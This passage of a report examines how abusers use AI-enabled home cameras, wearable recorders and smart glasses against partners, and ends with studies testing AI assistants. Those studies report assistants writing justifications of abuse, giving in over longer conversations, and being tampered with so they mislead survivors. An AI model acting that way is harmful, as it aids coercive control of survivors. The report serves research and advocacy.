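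The Crime and Policing Act also requires platforms to use hash matching. Software computes a short code, or hash, from a reported image, and platforms share the code so that each can block further copies. Sugiura expects that a survivor will then need to report an image only once. This works well when there are only a few real photographs. But an abuser with an image generator can make a different picture every day, and the survivor has to report each one.

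## 2023 to 2026: Home cameras and recorders that can be searched

An abuser with access to a camera in a survivor's home can use real recordings of her instead of fabricating them. Abusers were doing this with doorbell cameras, baby monitors and smart speakers well before those devices had AI features, but someone had to go through the recordings. Since late 2025, Google and Ring, Amazon's camera company, have offered consumers software that names the people in a video, describes what they are doing and finds a specific moment on request.

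### Connected homes before the AI features

Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail*, interviewed three survivors and 17 advocates in the United States between June 2022 and April 2023. They collected 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. Most involved watching or tracking someone, but some abusers also flickered the lights, changed the heating or locked a survivor out of her own house.

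| What abusers did | Participants who described it |
|---|---|
| Hid trackers in cars, bags or toys | 14 |
| Hid cameras in the survivor's home | 13 |
| Spied through cameras the survivor knew about | 11 |
| Read the activity logs of alarms, garage doors or lights | 5 |
| Kept access to known cameras after moving out | 4 |

The counts are rough at best. Four of the advocates were in the same focus group and could have been describing the same cases, and the participants were mostly white women in the Midwest. None of these patterns depends on a perception model.

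In most cases the abuser owned the account, so the devices were working as designed. One survivor believed her partner when he said he couldn't open their Ring doorbell on his phone, but she later found his phone listed in the settings as an authorised device. The doorbell kept a log of live viewing, but he could delete entries before she got home. After they separated, Amazon told her it couldn't unlink the doorbell from his account without his password.

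Courts can miss the same problem when a restraining order requires an abuser to leave the house but not to give up access to its cameras. He is then "not physically there, but digitally there", as this survivor put it. In another case, an abuser barred from the family home kept using recordings from its smart speaker, and prosecutors charged him with breaking his bail conditions.

Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, divide this kind of abuse into four phases: acquiring the device, recognising the abuse, acting on it and living apart. They start before the abuse because whoever sets up a device usually gets the owner's account, which lets them add and remove other users and see the history. Their proposals include asking at set-up who else lives in the house, which they admit relies on an abuser answering honestly.

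They also compare three ways of stalking a partner. Following her in person takes a lot of effort, and she may resist or others may see him. Using her phone takes less effort, but he needs her password or the phone itself. Using a smart home that he owns takes little effort and, in their view, carries little risk. They didn't measure effort or risk, and the case of the man charged over the smart speaker shows that the risk isn't always low. They seem right about the effort, which the newer features reduce further.

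### Names, descriptions and questions

Face recognition came to home cameras first. Google's Nest cameras had it by 2021, before the interviews with survivors and advocates. The owner names a face the camera has seen, and the software compares later faces with the small set of named ones. Ring's example of an alert from its *Familiar Faces* feature is "Chris at Front Door".

A vision-language model can then write a sentence describing each clip. The owner can search those descriptions in ordinary words, and Google's system also answers questions. Google's launch post, *Gemini for Home*, gives the example "What time did the kids get home?", and a Google product page gives the example of asking when a brother named Keith was at the front door. An abuser could ask the same questions about a partner.

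The companies have set different limits, and some apply only in certain places:

| | Ring | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone changes the settings | Face recognition is off | Descriptions and search stay off until someone accepts the terms |
| Who has control | Only the account owner manages faces; people with shared access see the names | All home members can open the face library; only adult administrators can use descriptions and search |
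| Where face recognition works | United States and Canada, except Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec | United States except Illinois, Canada, Japan and Australia, as of March 2026 |
| Finding one person | A filter shows all videos of a saved face | A search returns every event with a saved face |
| Consent | Tells the owner to notify people he saves, and to check whether the law requires explicit consent | Tells the user to get permission if the law requires it |

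The Google column combines three Google sources: *Learn about familiar face detection*, an earlier version of that page that lists the countries, and *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. By July 2026, descriptions and search were available in 20 countries, including Britain and Germany, where face recognition was not available. An abuser there could still search for "woman leaving with suitcase", which would be enough to identify her in a home where only one woman lives.

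Ring's *Getting started with Video Search* warns that its text search may return nothing for specific people or for questions, and describes a filter for harmful searches. An abuser can still find people by name using the separate filter for saved faces. In a July 2026 version, Ring also barred people with shared access from using the text search. If a similar rule applies to a survivor, she can't check what her abuser can find by searching for her.

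When the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked whether face recognition would always stay off by default, Ring (2025) answered only that customers could choose whether to turn it on. Having it off by default protects visitors from a careless owner, but it doesn't protect a woman whose husband wants the feature on and controls the setting.

Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)* describes an experimental feature that learns the usual pattern of activity at a home and sends an alert, with a written reason, only when something departs from it. Its obvious use is to warn residents about prowlers without alerting them to harmless activity. It also fits coercive control well, because an abuser who sets rules about when his partner may go out and who may visit wants to know about departures from routine.

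Many households can afford searchable home cameras. Google's searches and summaries require a $20-a-month subscription, according to the news site 9to5Google. *Gesichtserkennung für 35-Dollar-Kameras* (Schock, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google's face recognition also worked on a $35 Walmart camera. Apple announced home cameras with face recognition in October, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026).

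### A week of footage and one question

Suppose a house has three cameras that record continuously, and an abuser wants to know when his partner went out last week and when she came back. The cameras would have recorded 504 hours of video that week (3 × 24 × 7). Watching all of it at normal speed for eight hours a day would take 63 days.

That comparison flatters the new software, however, because many home cameras save only clips in which something moves. If each camera saves 40 clips a day, each 30 seconds long, the week comes to 840 clips:

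| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Watch continuous recordings | 504 hours |
| Watch every motion clip | 7 hours |
| Ask when she left and returned, then watch the 14 clips that match | 7 minutes |

The third row assumes that she went out once a day. Searching takes one-sixtieth of the time needed to watch the clips. An obsessive man could still spend an hour a day watching them, and some abusers already got part of the answer from a garage door's log. For them, the software would save effort more than it would reveal anything new.

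The larger change is in what an abuser can find out afterwards. Google offers 60 days of searchable history, which at the same rate would be 60 hours of clips. An abuser who becomes suspicious of a neighbour in March can ask about every visit since January, even if he had no reason to watch for the neighbour at the time. He can also follow his partner's ordinary days without asking anything, because Google's system sends the administrator a written summary every evening. The time it took to watch recordings used to protect people from much of the surveillance that cameras made possible, and this software largely removes that protection.

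According to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, the assistant can also remember facts about a household, such as the hours someone is at the office, and use them to answer a question about deliveries during that time. An abuser could use the same feature to ask about visitors who came while the abuser was at work.

### Wrong names and missing clips

Cameras above a door are likely to produce more false matches than the earlier face-search calculation suggested. By that calculation, false matches should be very rare in a collection of 50 people, which is also Ring's limit on saved faces, but it assumed an error rate typical of good photographs, which these cameras rarely take. Ring says its sharper cameras recognise faces only up to three or four metres away, and its older ones at about two metres. Hats, masks, poor light and quick movement make errors more likely.

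Neither Ring nor Google gives an error rate in its instructions. 9to5Google's *Google Home will try to make Nest Cam ‘Familiar Faces’ more reliable*, written by someone who uses the cameras every day, reports that the cameras fail to recognise people they see daily and mistake one person for another. This is one user's experience, but Google has changed the feature twice in response to such problems.

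Missed clips can mislead an abuser as badly as false matches. If the search in the example finds each relevant clip with 90% probability, and the errors are independent, it finds all 14 in only 23% of weeks (0.9¹⁴), so most weeks would be missing at least one departure or return. A man who finds a clip of his partner leaving at seven in the evening, but none of her returning, may conclude that she was out all night when the camera failed to recognise her in the dark.

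Written descriptions add errors of their own. Ring warns that they may be wrong when several people are doing different things at once. Even an accurate description may feed an accusation, because a hug between friends looks much like a hug between lovers.

### Conversations as text

Google's home cameras don't appear to describe what people say. The sounds they can report are all noises, such as footsteps, breaking glass, and screaming or crying, and they report them only when something visible has already triggered a recording. This is a useful model-level safeguard, because the technology already exists to build a camera that records a room and summarises every conversation in it, which would be far more intrusive.

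Automatic transcription turns speech into text, and a second step separates the speakers:

1. The software cuts the recording into short stretches of speech.
2. A neural network turns each stretch into a voice embedding, as in speaker recognition.
3. The software groups similar embeddings and labels each group as one speaker.
4. If someone has supplied a sample of a known voice, the software can replace the label with a name.

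Wearable recorders, sold as pins, pendants or wristbands, apply these steps to conversations during the day and pass the text to a language model for a summary. They are useful for people who take notes at work or have trouble remembering. They would also save an abuser time, much as searchable video does. If a device records three hours of talk a day, a week's recordings contain 21 hours, or about 189,000 words at 150 words a minute. An abuser could find each mention of a sister's address in that text within seconds, without listening to the recordings.

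Researchers measure transcription with the word error rate:

error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added and *N* the number of words people spoke. Even a rate of 5% would leave about 9,450 errors in that week of talk. The measure also weights all words equally, so dropping "not" from "I'm not seeing him" counts the same as dropping "um".

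Transcripts are usually less accurate when people talk over each other or stand far from the microphone, as in a kitchen argument. Some systems produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Software can also confuse the speakers and put the abuser's threat under the survivor's name. A summary hides these mistakes unless someone checks the recording, and a court should insist on hearing it.

### Who has to agree

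American federal law generally lets people record conversations they are part of, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California and several other states require everyone's consent. A husband who leaves a recorder running to catch his wife's calls with her mother isn't part of the conversation and has probably broken the law in any state. But if he wears a recorder whenever he is with her, he may be acting legally in much of the country. The same rule lets a survivor record an abuser's threats.

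Video from a camera the abuser owns is harder to challenge. About half of the people Stephenson and colleagues interviewed said that much abuse through connected devices isn't illegal in itself. One advocate thought that an abuser spying through their own doorbell might be grounds for a restraining order but not a criminal charge.

Laws on face data have had more effect, at least on the companies. Both companies switched off face recognition in Illinois, whose biometric law had already restrained Clearview. People elsewhere are now suing on other legal grounds. *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026), by the American law firm Baird Holm, describes proposed class actions against Amazon, filed in June, and Google, filed in July, over faces collected without consent. According to SmarterArticles, such suits concern delivery workers, neighbours, visitors and passers-by. A partner who lives with the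 camera's owner is in a different position, because the owner can claim that she agreed.

Where the cameras do recognise faces, the companies only tell the owner to get consent. Neither company's set-up instructions mention notifying the person whose face he saves or asking for her approval. On Ring, she can't remove herself, and if the owner deletes her, the camera adds her again as a new face the next time she comes home.

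A stricter law that needed every person's consent, without exception, would require a survivor who has moved out to ask her former husband before her own doorbell could recognise him. She might want the doorbell to recognise him so that it can warn her and provide evidence that he broke a restraining order. An exception for people with court orders would solve this, but many survivors never get a court order.

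### From one camera to the next

Person re-identification is recognising the same person across cameras without relying on the face. The software computes an embedding from the whole body, including build and clothing, and looks for a similar one in other footage. Because clothing counts, matching is fairly easy within a day and much harder after the person changes clothes.

Ordinary people can now use a simple version of it. In June 2026, Google announced that its cameras would use clothing to identify people whose faces aren't visible, Schoon reports in *Google Home finally has a plan to fix Nest Cam ‘Familiar Faces’*. By August, Google's instructions also mentioned body size. Nest cameras in one home share a face library, so after one camera sees a survivor's face at the front door, another may label her by name when it sees only her back. If her sister borrows her coat, the system may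 give the sister the survivor's name.

An abuser can't use these features to search a stranger's cameras. Ring has a function that searches across a neighbourhood, but it looks for lost dogs and wildfires. According to Consumer Reports, it is on by default and automatically scans footage from participating cameras, though their owners can decline to share what it finds. Privacy groups worry that Ring could extend it to people. EFF warns that in a city full of such cameras, someone could track all of a person's movements with a click. That would be much worse for a survivor in hiding than anything her abuser's own cameras could do, but Ring would have to change the product first.

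Wi-Fi signals can reveal people without a camera. A signal reaches a receiver directly and by bouncing off walls, furniture and bodies. At 5 gigahertz the wave is about 6 centimetres long, so a person moving a few centimetres changes how these signals combine at the receiver, and a model can learn to detect people from the changes. Some home routers already have simple motion detection based on this effect, which an abuser could use to tell whether anyone is at home.

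Identifying who is moving is much harder. Researchers typically train a model on a few volunteers in one room, and moving the furniture or adding a second person can disrupt the signals it has learned. High accuracy among a dozen known volunteers is therefore weak evidence that the model would work in an ordinary house with visitors. An abuser who can put a $35 camera by the door has little reason to use this method.

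### Looking for hidden cameras

Survivors can point to a visible doorbell camera, but Refuge's clients often fear cameras they can't see. In the American interviews, some participants said that survivors searched for hidden cameras only by eye, for example by using a flashlight to look for a lens. Detection tools existed, but Stephenson and colleagues report that they hadn't helped these survivors.

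People found several of the devices by accident. One survivor noticed a low-battery light, and in another home a Wi-Fi technician saw unfamiliar cameras connected to the router. Police, friends and technicians sometimes found devices too. When others searched and found nothing, the survivor didn't know whether there was no camera or they had missed it.

Some hidden-camera detectors shine a light and look for its reflection in a lens, some pick up radio transmissions, and some list the devices on the home network. Each can miss a camera that doesn't produce the sign it looks for, and each can react to harmless things, such as a shiny screw or a neighbour's television. A detection rate measured on a laboratory bench doesn't show how far a frightened person can trust a detector that finds nothing in her bedroom. A useful test would hide cameras in furnished rooms, have untrained people search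 for them, and include some rooms with no camera.

### Evidence from employers' homes

The most direct evidence about AI features in home cameras concerns employers, not partners. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (Such, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in Britain. AI features intensified the surveillance in their employers' homes and made it harder for the workers to negotiate any privacy. As in partner abuse, the person being filmed has less power than the person who controls the camera and may have nowhere else to go. But an employer doesn't share a bed or children with the worker, and 18 interviews can't show how common the problem is.

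The evidence that abusers use these search features against partners is mainly inference. Abusers have spied through home cameras, they often control the accounts, and companies have now added search to the same products. This is strong evidence that an abuser could use the new features and fairly good evidence that some do, but it doesn't show how many. Researchers could look first at men who have moved out, since four participants described such men watching through cameras. Ring and Google could help by giving every adult in a home a record of who searched for whom, which the owner couldn't delete. A survivor could take that record to an advocate or a judge, although an abuser who still lived with her might punish her for looking at it.

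## 2023 to 2026: Smart glasses, covert filming and face recognition

Camera glasses look much like ordinary glasses and go wherever the wearer goes, whereas a survivor can at least learn which rooms a fixed home camera covers. An abuser could wear them at the dinner table, when picking up the children or outside his former wife's office. So far, though, most of the evidence concerns men who film women they have never met.

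### What the glasses record

*Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium by the G7 countries' privacy regulators that France's CNIL coordinated, describes several kinds of glasses. The simplest only play music and make calls. The most common consumer models have an AI assistant and often a camera for photos and video, and others add a display. Microphones, satellite positioning and motion sensors can record what people say and where the wearer goes.

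Smart glasses have room for only a small battery and a modest processor, so much of the computing happens on other devices. An app on the wearer's phone receives the pictures, and the company's servers can answer questions about them. The maker can set limits at each of these points. But once the wearer has a video on his phone, he can send it to any other service, including a face search engine, and the maker cannot stop him.

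Contractors for Meta, which makes the best-known camera glasses with Ray-Ban, may also see the recordings. A lawsuit in California accuses Meta of not disclosing this human review. According to CNIL, reviewers may see nudity, sex and people using the bathroom. Meta has software to anonymise the people in the footage, but according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, workers told Swedish journalists that it often fails. An abuser who wears the glasses at home may therefore expose his partner to strangers without deliberately sharing anything.

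### The recording light

Smart glasses can film without the wearer holding up a camera, as phone users usually must, so manufacturers add a small light to warn people nearby. Meta told CNN, in a statement carried by ABC 17 News, that the light comes on whenever someone captures content and that the glasses detect attempts to cover it. TechRadar reports that the light stays on during recording and that Meta has taken steps to disable recording if someone tampers with it. Meta blames misuse on "small numbers of users" and says people should use the glasses respectfully, as they should a phone.

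The light only helps if the person being filmed notices it and knows what it means. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about smart glasses, found that users thought the light was hard to notice during the day and that many bystanders didn't know its purpose. As a hypothetical example, if half of the people filmed noticed the light and half of those understood it, only one in four would know from it that they were being filmed. Good measurements are lacking, and some of the G7 regulators have complained that nobody has tested the lights thoroughly in the field.

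Tamper detection is worth having but doesn't stop everyone. The Liberal Democrat MP Anna Sabine told Parliament in November 2026 that shops offer to remove the recording light entirely (Hansard, *Violence against Women and Girls*, 2026).

In one comment in the YouTube study, a user whose fiancée disliked him photographing her with his phone was pleased that "with my glasses, she doesn't even notice". This isn't evidence of abuse, but it is a fairly clear example of the light failing to inform someone who had already objected. The light has a different weakness when an abuser wants his partner to know he is watching, because she may see it but be afraid to ask him to stop.

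### The Harvard demonstration in 2024

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed in a video how someone wearing Meta's glasses could identify strangers using a system they called I-XRAY. The glasses sent video to a computer, where software picked out faces and passed them to a face search engine. A language model read the web pages that came back and worked out the person's name. The system then looked up the name on people-search sites, which collect public records and could supply an address, a phone number and the names of relatives. The students said they wanted to warn people, and they didn't release their code.

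Two students showed that they could identify people by connecting smart glasses that had no face recognition to other products already on sale. A refusal built into Meta's assistant wouldn't have stopped them, because they used other companies' software for the identification.

The video can't show how often the system failed or named the wrong person. Each step depends on the one before. If, for example, the face search finds a useful page for 60% of people, the model picks the right name from it 80% of the time, and the address is current 70% of the time, the system gives a correct address for about 34% of people (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). The system would also do badly in countries where such address records aren't public.

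The glasses were the least essential part, since a phone photo would have worked just as well. They matter more when an abuser wants to identify someone near his former partner, such as a new boyfriend or a worker leaving a shelter, because he can take the picture without raising a phone.

### 350 pick-up videos

The most systematic evidence of covert filming comes from a University of Sydney study of men who film themselves approaching women. The preprint *Harm Through the '#RizzCam'*, by Joanne Gray, Milica Stilinovic and colleagues, analyses 350 Instagram videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, the researchers searched for hashtags and keywords used by "pick-up artists", men who teach or perform seduction techniques online. Each video had to show a man approaching a woman in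 a public or semi-public place, apparently uninvited. The researchers kept videos that looked staged because intent is hard to judge and even staged videos may make the behaviour seem normal.

The University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) reports that researchers classified about 60% of interactions as potential harassment in a subset of the videos, those filmed covertly from the man's point of view. Fortune (2026) applied the 60% to all of the more than 350 videos, which appears to be a mistake. In about 43% of the videos analysed, or roughly 150 if the percentage refers to the full set, abusive comments exposed the women further, and some revealed personal details. The men had left comments open on 93.3% of the posts.

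More covert filming was associated with more severe harassment, but this doesn't establish that the glasses made the men behave worse. A man who intends to ignore a refusal has more reason to hide the camera, and a hostile encounter may attract more viewers.

These percentages don't measure how common covert filming is. The researchers looked specifically for unsolicited approaches, so a high rate of harassment is unsurprising, and a random sample of smart-glasses videos would include many more everyday scenes. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of tensions between wearers and bystanders, cites a report that sales of Meta's glasses had passed two million by July 2025. Even if a different owner had made each of the 350 videos, those owners would be less than 0.02% of buyers. That figure isn't a reliable estimate either, because it leaves out every video that a man kept to himself, sent to friends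 or posted without a hashtag the researchers searched for.

An abuser filming his partner would probably do one of those things, so the study has little bearing on partner abuse. Refuge has linked the glasses to the abuse its clients experience. It told Polyester, for the article *How Pick Up Artists Have Evolved Technologically*, that devices reach the market without proper thought about how people might use them to harm women. Refuge has relevant experience, but this was a warning rather than a report of particular cases.

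Public videos of strangers can still endanger a survivor. 404 Media recounts a BBC case in which someone posted a woman's phone number along with a video of her. Callers harassed her for weeks, and men came to her workplace repeating lines from the video. If the woman in such a video were hiding from her former husband, he could learn from it where she works, even if the man who posted it didn't know that anyone was looking for her.

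Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, promised to remove videos that harass people in this way. Almost a month later, 404 Media's reporter easily found pages of them. Moderators may struggle with these videos because a man chatting to a woman breaks no obvious rule, and they can't tell whether she knew about the camera.

### Meta's NameTag

The Harvard students had to send faces to outside services. In 2026 reporters found that Meta was preparing face recognition for the glasses itself, under the name NameTag. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* gives most of the sequence:

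| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Meta had built much of the NameTag code into its phone app, as WIRED later found |
| February | The New York Times reported from internal documents that Meta was considering a launch that year |
| April | More than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta abandon the plan |
| 4 June | WIRED reported that the code was in an app on more than 50 million phones |
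| 5 June | Meta released a version with nearly all of it removed |
| 8 June | Meta called the feature "purely exploratory" |

One of the internal documents reportedly proposed a launch in a "dynamic political environment", when civil-liberties groups would be busy with other things. In February, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities asking them to block the feature. The groups behind the April letter warned that stalkers and abusers could silently identify strangers in public, according to a WIRED extract published by EPIC (2026).

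The code WIRED found described a process that would run mainly on the wearer's phone:

1. The app receives a picture from the glasses, and three models find the faces, crop them and compute their embeddings.
2. The app compares each embedding with a database of faces stored on the phone.
3. If one matches, the wearer gets an alert that the app has recognised a person.
4. If none does, the app keeps the cropped face and its embedding for later processing.

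No customer could use NameTag. A security researcher who examined the code found that no part of the feature was running or sending face data to Meta, according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*.

Keeping unrecognised faces is the most troubling part of the design. A system that recognised only friends who had agreed to it might help blind people without exposing everyone else. Storing strangers' faces could let a jealous man learn that the person greeting his partner today also stood near her office three weeks ago. He would not have the person's name, but he might think he had proof of an affair.

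Errors would also increase as the app stored more faces. Suppose the wearer passes 200 people a day and the software makes one false match per million comparisons. With 50 friends in the database, it would make 10,000 comparisons a day (200 × 50) and about one false match every 100 days. If the app kept every stranger for a year and none appeared twice, the database would hold 73,000 faces. The software would then make 14.6 million comparisons and about 15 false matches a day. As with doorbell cameras, the real error rate would probably be higher.

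Before the WIRED report, Meta had said that competitors offered face recognition and "we do not", as quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*. When WIRED asked how NameTag would work, Meta spokesman Andy Stone answered that "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". Meta hadn't released the feature, but the app already contained three working parts of a face-recognition system and a finished alert.

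Meta didn't explain why it removed the code. It also didn't answer WIRED's questions about whether it already had a database of face profiles and how long the app would keep strangers' faces. Stone said the company had made no final decision. A few fragments of the code remained, including an inactive link meant to open a recognised person's profile. If Meta releases NameTag, it might argue that it collects nothing because the matching happens on the customer's phone. That could make laws like the one in Illinois harder to apply.

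### Detecting glasses nearby

Yves Jeanrenaud, a professor, wrote a free app called Nearby Glasses that warns people when smart glasses may be close. Such apps scan for the Bluetooth messages that glasses send and check them for signs of a known manufacturer. An alert can prompt a woman in a café to look around, which is useful if she didn't know such glasses existed.

An alert from the app can't show who is wearing the glasses or whether they are filming. Another product from the same company may also trigger it, and the app can't detect glasses that aren't transmitting. If a survivor's husband wears camera glasses all day, the app would only tell her what she already knows. It is more useful to a survivor who meets her ex-partner to hand over the children and may not know that his new glasses have a camera.

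A better signal would have to come from the glasses. The Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection, suggested years ago that very small devices could broadcast a notice that they are recording. Apple and Google's shared format for trackers already includes a bit that marks a tag as separated from its owner. A similar bit in the glasses' messages could mean "recording now", and phones could alert people only when it was on. This would greatly reduce warnings about glasses that weren't filming. But rival manufacturers would have to cooperate, and glasses, unlike trackers, can work without transmitting anything.

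Other researchers want the person being filmed to send the signal. Work cited in *Mind the Gap* let people use tags and hand gestures to control how a camera treated them, and *BLINDSPOT* (2025) also has the bystander signal her wishes. The camera could then blur her face before saving the picture. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) considers signals that reach more than one sense, for people who can't notice a light at that moment.

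These designs depend on the camera responding to the signal. That may be enough when the wearer is a polite stranger, but an abuser can choose a device that ignores the signal, and a woman he has threatened may signal that she agrees. If the system films by default, she also has to opt out. Recording faces only after people signal consent would be safer, but it would make the glasses nearly useless for filming a street or a crowded party.

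### Places that ban them

Britain's Parliament will ban smart glasses in its buildings from 7 December 2026, according to *Britain bans smart glasses from parliament* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses face ban across UK Parliament estate* (The News International, 2026) explains that the rule also covers camera badges and some headphones but exempts phones and current smartwatches, and that people may get exceptions for disability or medical care. The exemption for phones makes sense if the concern is hidden recording, because a phone is easier to see. *Smart glasses banned in Senedd until further notice* (Price, 2026) reports that the Welsh Parliament has barred its members from using the glasses until it completes a review.

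Bans like these work best where staff already check people at the door. A pub or swimming pool would have to rely on employees recognising glasses that manufacturers design to look ordinary. Sabine objected that banning the glasses only in certain places suggests to women that they are safe only there.

Shelters, family courts and centres where separated parents hand over children could benefit most from banning smart glasses on their premises. Courts in Philadelphia already do this. These bans don't apply in the home, however, where an abusive partner has the most opportunity to film.

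### The British debate

Sabine opened a debate on smart glasses and violence against women in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, on 4 November 2026. She described women waking after a night out to find that videos of them had gone viral. A teacher had told her that his pupils learn to ask for consent, yet a girl being filmed has to approach the man and ask him to stop. Sabine also objected that when a wearer accepts Meta's terms, the company can train AI on footage of people who never agreed to them.

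The safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, replied that the government was looking at restricting the glasses in certain settings and "restricting the sale to certain users" (Guardian report, quoted in Black, 2026, *Mixed messages on smart glasses*). Kaur also said filming in some places, such as courts, could already break the law, and that NHS England and the Department for Education were examining wearable technology. The government gave no timetable, according to *UK Weighs Smart-Glasses Restrictions After MPs Raise Privacy Concerns* (EconoTimes, 2026).

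Kaur also called the glasses a "gamechanger" for visually impaired people. Smart glasses can warn someone with poor peripheral vision about hazards while leaving both hands free, and some help people hear. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised the makers of a smart-glasses app through its testing programme. The app reminds people of tasks and objects around the house.

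Sabine had met the Royal National Institute of Blind People, which she said didn't want to become "a fig leaf for Meta". She said the institute values the technology, but its members worry about surveillance as much as anyone else. She added that Meta hadn't designed its glasses for blind people and could have served them much better. Her account suggests that protecting bystanders doesn't have to take something away from blind users, who are bystanders themselves. A blind survivor may face an additional risk if her abuser set up her glasses and can open the app that stores her pictures.

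On 30 November the Liberal Democrats proposed selling camera glasses only to blind and partially sighted people. *UK Urged to Limit Camera Smart Glasses to Blind Buyers Only* (Faisal, 2026) reports that buyers would need a certificate of vision impairment or an assessment from an NHS specialist, and that passing the glasses on would be an offence. The glasses would need lights and shutter sounds that the wearer couldn't switch off. The proposal would make casual purchases much harder, but it would exclude deaf people and people with memory problems who might benefit from the glasses. It wouldn't affect other hidden cameras, which Refuge's clients already find in their homes.

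A complete ban looks less likely. In TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons*, one expert said it would seem too restrictive and wouldn't fit how Britain usually regulates technology.

### Where data-protection law stops

Filming in public isn't in itself unlawful in Britain, according to the law firm Edwin Coe. Data-protection law exempts purely personal or household recording, but the exemption generally ends when the wearer posts the video publicly. A pick-up artist who posts videos on Instagram therefore needs a lawful reason to use a woman's image, while a husband who films his wife in the kitchen and keeps the video may not be covered by data-protection law at all. Regulators advise wearers to tell people about the camera and get their consent where necessary, but this does little to protect the wife because her husband can ignore the advice.

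Criminal law may protect her better, especially against intimate filming. The Independent reported government plans to make it an offence to take intimate images without consent or to install equipment for doing so. The law is less clear about ordinary footage. According to Westminster Brief's *Non-consensual Filming*, an MP complained in March 2026 that covert videos of women fall into "a legal grey area between voyeurism and harassment", and the minister Jess Phillips replied that the law on sex-based harassment in public should apply where the conduct amounts to harassment. Because that law is about public places, a survivor filmed at home would need to rely on the offence of coercive control, with the recordings as part of the pattern of behaviour.

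Regulators have more power over the manufacturers. The Information Commissioner's Office said it was writing to Meta about the human review of footage, and Italy's regulator had earlier sent the company formal questions about the glasses. Regulators could require proper field tests of the recording light, or a broadcast signal that other people's phones can detect, without investigating individual wearers.

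## 2026: Tests of whether AI systems refuse to help an abusive partner

In 2026, academic researchers published the first direct tests of how AI assistants respond to requests that would help someone control a partner. Developers had already tested whether their assistants refuse to name a stranger in a photograph. Nearly all of the 2026 tests concern written text, so they show more about whether an assistant will help an abuser persuade or frighten his partner than about whether it will help him watch her.

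### Four scenarios on commercial assistants

In *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026), Haesoo Kim of Cornell University and two co-authors imagined four ways an abuser might use conversational AI, then tried them on commercial products. The scenarios included generating harassment, producing material to pressure a survivor or make her doubt her memory, and tampering with an assistant so that it gave biased answers. *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support*, an unsigned paper that cites the study, names the products as ChatGPT and Gemini. The assistants refused blunt requests but did not always keep refusing over a longer conversation.

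The tampering scenario is the most distinctive because the abuser manipulates the assistant that the survivor asks for advice. If she asks whether her partner's behaviour is normal, she could get an answer he had arranged. He would probably need access to her account or device.

Kim describes kinds of weakness without giving rates, so the study shows that this abuse is possible but not how often an ordinary user would succeed. Kim includes surveillance among the patterns of abuse, but the scenarios mostly concern what an assistant writes, and Kim mentions no test with a photograph or recording.

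### A wife or a stranger

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, measured refusals more precisely. On 21 December 2025 they sent 1,600 requests in English to each of six AI systems. Every request asked for a short message in which a man justified his abuse to the woman he was abusing. The requests varied in four ways:

- the relationship, from marriage to none at all (five types)
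- the behaviour, which was image-based abuse, tracking or monitoring, repeated sexual messages, or threats (four types)
- whether she had ever consented (four types)
- how strongly she had resisted, from silence to blocking him or consulting a lawyer (four levels)

That makes 320 combinations (5 × 4 × 4 × 4), each in five slightly different wordings.

| System | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% |
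| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% |
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0.0% |

The researchers counted a message as compliance even if it came with a warning, which seems right because the abuser can delete the warning. Counting only messages without a warning would lower Claude's compliance rate from 3.4% to 0.7%.

The two strict systems complied more often when the woman was a partner than when she was a stranger. Claude wrote the message for 30 of the 320 requests about a wife or live-in partner and one of the 320 about a stranger. ChatGPT complied with 15.3% of requests about wives and live-in partners, 19.1% of those about other long-term partners and 3.4% of those about strangers.

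To isolate the effect, Lyu and colleagues then used 300 pairs of requests that were identical except for the description of the woman, such as "my wife" or "a stranger". ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the woman was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. These multipliers don't apply to requests in general, because the researchers favoured combinations that had already produced some compliance. Compliance was also higher for partners in the balanced set of 1,600 requests.

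In other requests, an AI system could reasonably treat partners and strangers somewhat differently, since many couples share their locations and hardly anyone has a good reason to track a stranger. That may help explain why 37 of Claude's 54 compliant answers concerned monitoring. It doesn't excuse them, because the requests described a woman who was uncomfortable with what the man was doing or had told him to stop.

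The test included no images or audio. A quarter of the requests concerned tracking or monitoring, and even those asked the system to defend the behaviour, not to find anyone. A well-worded defence could still help an abuser wear down his partner's objections.

The researchers tested a short notice placed before each request, stating that European law applied and that any answer supporting digital violence against women would count as harmful. With the notice, all six systems refused almost every request. The lenient systems could evidently detect the abuse, and their developers could add such a notice by default. But every request in the test came from an abuser, so the result doesn't show whether the notice would also make the systems refuse to help survivors.

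When challenged afterwards, the systems agreed that their answers had been harmful, but in new conversations Claude and ChatGPT again complied with at least 96% of the same requests.

### An apology letter in nine languages

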